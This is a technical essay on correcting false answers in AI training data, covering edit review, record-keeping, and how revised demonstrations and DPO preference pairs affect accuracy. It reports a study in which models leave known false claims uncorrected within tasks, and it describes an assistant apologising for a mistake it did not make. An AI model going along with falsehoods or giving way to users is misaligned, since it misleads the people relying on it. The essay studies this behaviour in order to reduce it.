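| Replace "Physics" with "Chemistry" | still false, since Irène Joliot-Curie won the chemistry prize before Hodgkin, and no longer an answer to the question |
| Replace Hodgkin's name with Maria Goeppert Mayer's | the name is right, but the year and the reason are false |
| Replace the name and the year | the reason is still false |
| Replace the name and the year, and delete the reason | true |
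| Replace the name, the year and the reason | true if the new reason is right, which takes another source |

The fourth edit is the smallest one that leaves no false claim. The fifth gives the reader more information, and an editor with a good source for Goeppert Mayer's work on the atomic nucleus should prefer it. A program that only minimised the number of changed words would choose the first.

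A model may also notice a falsehood and leave it uncorrected. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims from 21 subject areas. They presented each claim first by itself and then inside an ordinary work request that described a task, specified the output and discouraged unrequested comments. Another language model judged whether each response corrected the claim or went along with it.

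| Model | Corrected the claim by itself | Also corrected it within a task | Share of corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
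| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.1, for example, corrected 289 claims by themselves but went along with 259 of those within a task.

These rates probably overstate how often a model would let an error through in a single request. Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten versions of the task for each claim and report how many tries it took before a model complied (a median of 1 to 4), so they seem to count a claim as a failure if the model complied even once. The instruction to avoid extra comments may also have kept models from pointing out errors. Newer models may behave differently.

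Chen and colleagues examined the internal workings of Qwen3.5-9B to find out whether it had overlooked the errors. They used 134 claims that the model corrected when they were presented alone but not when they were part of a task. The model found the false words about equally improbable in both settings, and their perplexities had a correlation of 0.96. However, the model's early layers gave the claim only about 60% as much attention when it was part of a task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the error but is already inclined to comply with the task when it chooses a response.

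Equal perplexity is not conclusive evidence that the model recognized the statement as false in both cases, because a statement's wording can also make it improbable. The model's corrections of the same claims elsewhere are stronger evidence that it had the knowledge. The researchers also took the average difference between the model's internal states in the two settings and added it back during a task. The correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%, which supports the view that the request, rather than a lack of knowledge, had prevented the corrections.

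Requests to shorten, translate or tidy an answer are tasks of this kind, although Chen and colleagues did not test models on editing training data. A model told to turn answer A into three bullet points without commentary may well produce bullet points about Hodgkin without correcting any factual errors. A developer who runs a collection through a model to improve its grammar should not assume that the model will also catch the factual errors. It is better to ask about each claim separately before asking for any new text. The high scores in the table's second column suggest that this works when models can recall the correct facts, but they do not show how well it works for obscure claims.

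### Reviewing and recording an edit

Whether a person or a model drafts a correction, someone else should check it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues relied only on experts, who still missed crucial details in some examples and changed their minds after discussing them. A workable process has five steps:

1. The editor quotes the false words, proposes new text, and gives a source for every fact that the new text adds.
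2. A program checks that the new text is not empty, that the source opens, and that no other answer has changed.
3. A second person compares the old answer, the new answer and the source, then accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back with a comment.
4. The project saves the new text as a new version and keeps the original.
5. The project marks every rating, ranking and later message that depends on the old text.

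Question-and-answer sites already review edits in a similar way. On Stack Internal Enterprise, a site that companies run for their own staff, any user can suggest an edit to another person's post. Stack Internal's *Why can people edit my posts* explains that suggestions from low-reputation users wait in a queue until an authorised user reviews them. Moderators, administrators and users with a high enough reputation can edit posts immediately. That exemption makes sense where many people read each post and can object to a bad edit. Few people read a training collection closely, so it is safer to review every edit there, even those by experienced editors.

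The record of an edit to answer A might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer and version | A, version 2 |
| Original | version 1, stored in full |
| False words | "Dorothy Hodgkin", "1964" and the reason for the prize |
| Change | name and year replaced, reason deleted |
| Reason for the change | Hodgkin's prize was for chemistry |
| Source | a list of women laureates, with its address and the date of access |
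| Editor and reviewer | volunteer 12 and volunteer 31 |
| Date of approval | 5 March 2026 |
| Collection version | 1.4 |

The original answer has to be kept because the reviewer may be wrong, and because researchers need both texts to test a flagging method or compare training results. The approval date helps editors find claims that later events can make false. If an editor approved a claim about "the last woman to win the physics prize" in 2017, a search for old approvals about prizes and records would find it so that it could be checked again. The collection's version number identifies which texts a model was trained on.

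A rough calculation shows how much review can help. Suppose editors propose 1,000 corrections and 100 of them are wrong. Each reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong corrections and 5% of the right ones. If there are two reviewers, both must approve a correction.

| Review | Wrong edits accepted | Right edits rejected | Share of accepted edits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
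| One reviewer | 30 | 45 | 3.4% |
| Two independent reviewers | 9 | 88 | 1.1% |

If a reviewer rejects a right edit, the editor can answer the objection and submit the edit again. The figures in the last row hold only if reviewers make their mistakes independently. If 20 of the 100 wrong edits reflect a misconception that every reviewer shares, two reviewers will accept about 27 wrong edits instead of 9.

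In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw an AI checker's reasoning and verdict repeated its mistakes. The review form could therefore hide the editor's argument until the reviewer has reached a provisional verdict from the old answer, the new answer and the source. This precaution is especially useful when a model drafts the edit, because the model's explanation will sound convincing whether or not the edit is right.

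A second reviewer makes checking claims more expensive, so a project with a small budget may have to choose which edits get one. Edits that add names, numbers or medical advice deserve the most attention because they introduce new claims, while those that only delete a false statement are the easiest to approve.

### Ratings, rankings and replies to the old text

Quality ratings apply only to the version that people rated. A score of five for the original answer A is not a reliable measure of the corrected one, which may be shorter and less impressive. The project should keep the score with version 1 and collect a new one for version 2.

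Correcting an answer affects only the pairs in a ranking that include it. Each of the K answers appears in K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so changing one puts 2/K of the pairs in doubt. If an editor corrects one of four answers, 3 of the 6 pairs need to be reviewed again. With nine answers, 8 of the 36 pairs do. Discarding the whole ranking would waste the other 28 pairs, which are still valid, but keeping it unchanged would apply eight old judgments to a new text. Pairs that compare the corrected answer with a false one need no new vote on accuracy.

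Later messages in a conversation are harder to repair. Suppose a user reads the original answer A and asks, "What did Hodgkin discover with her X-rays?" A reply then describes her work on penicillin. Both messages make sense after the original, but not after a corrected answer that never mentions Hodgkin. If three users in a branching collection continue from the same answer and each of their messages has two replies, editing that answer affects nine later messages.

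Correcting only the first answer is worse if the user has already spotted the mistake. The user writes, "Are you sure? I thought it was Maria Goeppert Mayer", and the assistant apologises and agrees. This exchange shows well how to accept a correction, but if an editor changes only the first answer, the user now questions a correct answer and then suggests the same name, and the assistant apologises for a mistake it didn't make. A model trained on such conversations might learn to give way when users question a correct answer.

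There are several ways to avoid this:

- **Keep the old conversation as it was**, and add the corrected answer as a new branch with no later messages. This preserves everything, but the false answer must not serve as a demonstration.
- **End the conversation at the edited answer.** This is simple and safe, but it loses the later messages, some of which may be good.
- **Edit the later messages too.** This keeps a full conversation, but it takes the most work, and changing a user's question means inventing something that nobody asked.

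The first option is usually the best. A developer can still train on the assistant's later replies by keeping the false answer as context and excluding its tokens from the loss. The model then learns to apologize for the mistake without learning to make it.

Copies of the collection will also keep the old text. TuluDPO, for instance, includes data from UltraFeedback, so correcting an answer in UltraFeedback does not change the copies of TuluDPO that people have already downloaded. If the collection publishes a list of changes, with an ID number and version for each answer, the maintainers of mixtures like TuluDPO can find and correct the affected examples.

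## Training on corrected answers

Correcting false answers makes a collection more accurate, but a model trained on it won't necessarily make fewer false statements. It may instead learn a longer or warmer style from the edits. The result also depends on whether the developer replaces the old answer with the corrected one as a demonstration or uses both as a preference pair, with the corrected answer as the chosen one.

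### Revised demonstrations

In *CoachLM*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested revised demonstrations on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples. Seventeen language experts took a random sample of 6,000, set aside 1,088 as unsuitable, and revised 2,301 of the rest. They worked from a list of nine qualities, including correctness, and kept revising each example until it scored at least 95 out of 100. The work took 129 person-days.

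Revising all of Alpaca this way would have cost too much, so Liu and colleagues trained a model, CoachLM, to imitate the experts. They started from ChatGLM2, a chatbot model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it on the 30% of revisions that changed the most text, about 700 examples. CoachLM then revised nearly the whole collection.

The comparison used copies of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, each trained on a different version of the Alpaca dataset. PandaLM, a model built to judge answers, compared each copy's answers with reference answers. The table gives the win rates, counting a tie as half a win. The number in each test's name is its number of prompts.

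| Training data | CoachLM150 | PandaLM170 | Vicuna80 | Self-Instruct252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 48.0% | 62.6% | 38.8% | 53.8% |
| The community's cleaned version | 46.7% | 62.9% | 41.9% | 52.8% |
| Only the 9,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest | 49.7% | 65.9% | 38.1% | 55.6% |
| Original with the experts' revisions added | 52.0% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Revised by CoachLM | 67.7% | 83.5% | 46.9% | 76.0% |

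The experts' revisions covered less than 5% of the collection and raised the win rates by 1.2 to 4.0 points. CoachLM's revisions raised them by 8 to 22 points. Three human reviewers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, also preferred the model trained on CoachLM's revisions. They gave its answers an average of 64.3 out of 100, compared with 58.6 for the original model's.

### Accuracy, length and detail

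Of the answers the experts revised, only 6.7%, about 154, mainly needed a factual mistake, miscalculation or lapse of common sense corrected. The largest group, 43.7%, mainly needed more explanation, background or points of view. Most of the experts' work had little to do with factual accuracy, though some of the other revisions may also have corrected a wrong fact.

CoachLM's training favoured long additions even more. It used the 30% of revisions that changed the most text, which would usually exclude a correction that only replaced one wrong name. Each training example came with an instruction to add detail and logical steps and improve the grammar, but the instruction didn't mention accuracy. The average answer grew from 43.9 words to 143.1. One evaluator described a case where CoachLM expanded on a made-up statement as if it were true.

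The choice of starting model also had a large effect. When Liu and colleagues trained revisers on all the experts' revisions, the win rate on CoachLM150 rose from 48.0% to 56.7% with ChatGLM2 as the reviser but only to 49.3% with LLaMA. LLaMA's gain is equivalent to two answers on 150 prompts. Much of ChatGLM2's gain may therefore come from what it had learned before this training.

ChatGPT also rated the accuracy of the answers in the collection, and the share scoring above 4.5 out of 5 rose from 17.7% to 78.9% after revision. But it gave each answer one overall score instead of checking each claim, and a longer, better-organised answer may look more accurate. The study is good evidence that revising training answers makes models' responses preferred overall, but it does not show whether the models became more truthful.

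It also does not settle whether revising is better than discarding, because the revised collection had 52,000 examples with much longer answers, while the filtered one had about 9,000. A fair comparison would start with the same false answers and train one model on minimal corrections and another on sound replacements of similar length and difficulty. Both models would then answer factual questions that appear in neither collection. A third model trained on expanded corrections would show how much of any gain comes from detail.

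### Edits as preference pairs

Pairing a corrected answer with its original gives the model a direct comparison between a true statement and a false one. Suppose an editor corrects answer A in the Nobel example, replacing Dorothy Hodgkin's name, date and reason for the prize with Maria Goeppert Mayer's. The corrected text, A′, becomes the chosen answer, and A becomes the rejected one.

DPO trains on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Both answers begin with the same words, so the probabilities of those words cancel exactly:

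log π(A′) − log π(A) = log( p(Goeppert Mayer) / p(Hodgkin) ) + the difference over the rest of the text

Here π is the probability of a whole answer, and p is the probability of a name given the shared opening. The probabilities of later words that the two answers share cancel only approximately, because those words follow a different name in each answer. Most of the difference still comes from the parts the editor changed.

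B also has the right name, but a model trained to prefer B to A could reduce its loss by learning to write short, plain answers. A′ and A have nearly the same length and style, so a model trained to prefer A′ to A has little to learn except the correction.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tried such pairs on a model that describes images. In answers to 1,400 prompts, annotators rewrote the parts that didn't match the picture. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Wrong objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20.3% and wrong numbers for 16.5%.

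They also gave the corrected words more weight in the loss. Their version of DPO replaces an answer's log-probability with a weighted average:

score = ( Σ log p over unchanged tokens + γ Σ log p over corrected tokens ) / N

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5, which raises the corrected tokens' share of the total weight from 10% to 36% in an answer of 60 tokens with 6 corrected. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) similarly argues for detailed feedback, because a made-up claim is often only a small part of an otherwise sound answer and one reward for the whole answer is too coarse. *Mask-DPO* (2025) applies this idea to language models with signals about the factual accuracy of each sentence.

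The next table gives the share of answers in which human annotators found at least one false statement about the image. The first test has 146 prompts, 96 of which come from the second test, so the two columns are not independent.

| Model | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin, the starting model | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| After training on an existing set of image questions | 65.1% | 58.3% |
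| The same, plus corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| The same, plus corrections with extra weight on corrected words | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The share on MHumanEval fell by 19.2 points, but half of that drop came from the existing question set. The corrections and the weighted loss together account for the other 9.6 points. Weighting beat ordinary DPO by the equivalent of about three answers out of 146, which could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues also report a 34.8% relative reduction in false statements, but that figure covers only wrong objects. The relative reduction for errors of all types is 26%.

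Training on corrections also took far fewer examples than training on rankings. With 200 corrections, the model made about as many false statements as one trained on 2,200 human rankings from another project. The two projects also used different prompts and annotators, so the form of the feedback may not explain the whole advantage.

These results are evidence about accuracy, but the task was easier in one important way because an image model can look at the picture to see whether a chair is there, whereas a language model asked who won a Nobel prize has to recall the winner. Learning to rely on evidence in the prompt may therefore help an image model with new pictures more than learning one laureate's name helps a language model with other questions.

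*The Dawn After the Dark*, a 2024 study, is closer to the Nobel case because it tested corrections of text. GPT-4 rewrote answers that contained false statements, in up to five rounds, until none remained. A reward model trained on the false and corrected answers then guided reinforcement learning. The trained model made fewer false statements, especially on biomedical and general questions, but improved only slightly on science questions. Its answers also became more concise, so part of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

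### Revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues compared revised pairs with other kinds of preference pair in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They used the chatbot model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer for clarity, correctness and engagement, and the revision became the chosen answer in the pair. They call this method CLAIR.

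They trained the model with ordinary DPO and several other losses. One of these, their own variant APO-zero, explicitly pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. They tested the model on MixEval-Hard, whose questions have known answers and cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning and code. The table gives the gain in percentage points over the model before this training, on the June and August 2024 versions of the test.

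| Chosen and rejected answers | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision and the model's original | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two answers from the model, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| A new GPT-4-turbo answer and the model's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both the first and last rows, but the model improved only when it learned from revisions of its own answers. This supports using pairs with fewer irrelevant differences. The advantage over ranked pairs is less clear. With APO-zero, it was 3 points on the June version but only 0.6 on the August version. The scores also come from the best of 18 checkpoints in each training run, so they are somewhat inflated.

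The revisions were large for edits described as "minimal". Turning an original answer into its revision took 1,108 single-character changes on average, only 12% fewer than turning one of the model's own answers into another. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital. The test score also combines factual knowledge with other skills, so CLAIR is only indirect evidence that correcting one false claim at a time helps.

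### When the correct answer loses probability

DPO can make the correct answer less likely even when every label is right. Its loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains, a model can therefore reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the chosen answer also becomes less likely.

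Suppose a model gives the correct answer, Goeppert Mayer, a probability of 0.40, the wrong answer, Hodgkin, 0.30, and all other names together 0.30. After DPO training, these probabilities are 0.20, 0.03 and 0.77. With a scaling factor of 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.18 because Goeppert Mayer has become more likely relative to Hodgkin. But the model is now half as likely to give the correct answer, and it usually gives another wrong name.

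*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and traces it to how a model represents tokens. Before each new token, the model has an internal state, a list of numbers, and it has a list of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. When the chosen and rejected answers are each one token long, training moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. If those two tokens' lists are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may raise another token's score more than the chosen token's.

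The table gives an invented example with two numbers per list and three possible first names. The chosen list minus the rejected list is (0, 1), so a small training step adds 0.1 to the second number in the model's state.

| First name | List | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria (chosen) | (3, 1) | 60.0% | +0.1 | 57.1% |
| Dorothy (rejected) | (3, 0) | 20.0% | 0 | 17.2% |
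| Lise | (0, 4) | 20.0% | +0.4 | 25.7% |

Maria's score rises, but Lise's rises four times as much. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, Maria's probability falls even though her score moves further ahead of Dorothy's.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. In over 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, and training reduced the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

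This is risky for factual questions, which may have only one right answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics and reasoning, where several studies found that DPO tends to make models worse. The lost probability does no harm if it goes to another wording of the right answer.

Corrected answers look especially vulnerable because they closely resemble the originals. Pal and colleagues proposed a small edit distance, meaning that few characters differ, as a cause of the problem. But when Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs with different edit distances, the distance did not predict which chosen answers would lose probability. Their own measure, called CHES, did:

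CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

S is the sum of the model's internal states over all the tokens in an answer, and the dot stands for the multiplication used to score tokens. A higher CHES means a greater risk. CHES is zero for two identical answers and often positive when the rejected answer is similar but longer. This suggests extra caution with corrections that mostly delete text. For instance, the editors of the Chinese answers mostly shortened them, so the rejected answer would usually be the longer one in pairs made from their work.

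One of several remedies is to filter the training pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. With factual corrections, however, this filter would probably remove many of the small edits the developer wanted to use.

A second remedy keeps the pairs but adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Smaug, the method from Pal and colleagues, as an added term of this kind for answers that differ by small edits. A simple version is

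loss = DPO loss − λ log π(chosen)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example where Goeppert Mayer's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the DPO loss falls by 0.51, but with λ = 1 the penalty rises by 0.69. The total loss therefore goes up, and training would no longer favour the change.

This protection can reduce alignment performance. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares several remedies on UltraFeedback. Ordinary DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment performance, while DPO with a similar added term scored 4.25 and 8.45. Those pairs were not factual corrections, so the reduction may be different for edited answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies loss functions designed to avoid the problem.

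The results for corrected pairs are mixed. Ordinary DPO still reduced false statements in RLHF-V, but with CLAIR's revisions it gained almost nothing on the June test. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that DPO first raised the probabilities of both answers and then lowered them, so displacement may explain part of its poor result. A developer can watch for displacement by tracking the probability of the corrected answers on held-out pairs. Asking the model the questions also helps, because the probability might have moved to another correct wording or to Lise Meitner.

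### Facts the model does not know

Training on a correct answer can also make a model less accurate. If the model does not know who won the prize, training it to answer "Maria Goeppert Mayer" rewards it for producing a name it had no basis to choose. It may learn to produce names just as confidently for other questions.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short questions about facts such as places, founders and occupations. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, before it had any chatbot training. To find out which answers the model could already give, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random ones. The right answer never appeared for 36% of the facts, which they counted as unknown.

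They then trained versions of the model on one category of facts at a time, using only correct answers, and tested them on new questions. For the first column of results, they stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, after about 5 to 10 passes over the data.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy when stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
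| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only a random answer ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Long training on unknown facts even reduced the model's accuracy on test questions it had originally answered reliably, from 95.6% when training stopped early to 55.8% after 50 passes.

The timing matters because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results of runs that mixed the two:

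accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half has a predicted accuracy of about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, the prediction falls to 36.4%. When training stopped early, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of them.

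The safest gains from correcting demonstrations should come from facts that the model sometimes gets right. If the model names Goeppert Mayer in seven of ten fresh answers, a corrected demonstration mainly teaches it to use information it already has. If it names her in none of them, the correction may take effect slowly and could do harm in a long training run. This weakens one argument against discarding answers, since a model may learn less from specialists' answers on obscure subjects than their content suggests.

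A model that always answers "Hodgkin" is harder to classify. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the right answer is unknown to this model, as it is to one that guesses a different name every time. But a correction is most needed here, and leaving the false demonstration in place would strengthen the error. The study doesn't separate firmly learned falsehoods from missing knowledge, so it can't show whether the two respond differently to correction.

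It also tested only short answers from one model that is now old, and it trained for 50 passes, compared with one pass per stage in PrefCleanBench. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings might apply to DPO, but they did not test this.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a model becomes more likely to produce names from newly learned facts, even in unrelated contexts. A model taught about Goeppert Mayer might therefore give her name when asked about another physicist. The paper also cites a finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the training answers to questions that were unfamiliar to them. If so, including some training answers that admit to not knowing could help, provided the model doesn't know the answers to those questions.

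### Models already trained on the error

Correcting a collection of answers does not change a language model or reward model that was already trained on it. Someone has to train the model again or change its parameters in some other way.

The most thorough remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the faulty data and repeat the later training with the corrected collection. This may mean repeating several stages. If answer A was used as a demonstration and was also marked as the better answer in its preference pairs, replacing only the demonstration leaves a reward model that still scores the Hodgkin answer higher. With DPO, training limits how far the new model moves from a reference model, so a reference model that learned answer A will pull the new one back towards the error.

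Retraining from an earlier version takes a lot of computation when many later stages depend on it, so a developer may prefer to continue training the current model on corrections. Yu and colleagues did this with Muffin. Their final stage of training, on 1,400 corrected answers, took less than an hour on eight A100 processors, so updating a model can be quick once the corrections exist. This training reduced false statements, but more than half the model's answers on MHumanEval still contained them.

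Preference pairs are also well suited to updating an existing model. A pair is more useful when the rejected answer is a mistake the model tends to make, because the model has less to unlearn from an answer it would never have written. The developer can have the model answer the prompts in the corrected collection, then pair its false answers with checked corrections. The risks of displacement and of training on unknown facts still apply.

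Corrective unlearning aims instead to remove the influence of known bad examples without retraining the model from scratch. This may not be enough to fix factual errors. After unlearning the demonstration about Hodgkin, a model might go back to naming Goeppert Mayer, or it might name Meitner, depending on what it had learned before. It may also have learned the same falsehood from web pages, and unlearning the demonstration would not remove their influence.

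Whichever method developers use, they should test the updated model with more than one question. It should name Goeppert Mayer when the question is reworded, and it should still answer that Hodgkin won the chemistry prize in 1964. Questions about unrelated laureates would show whether the model now gives Goeppert Mayer's name in answers where it doesn't belong. Developers should also ask the old model the same questions, because otherwise an earlier error could look like damage from the update.
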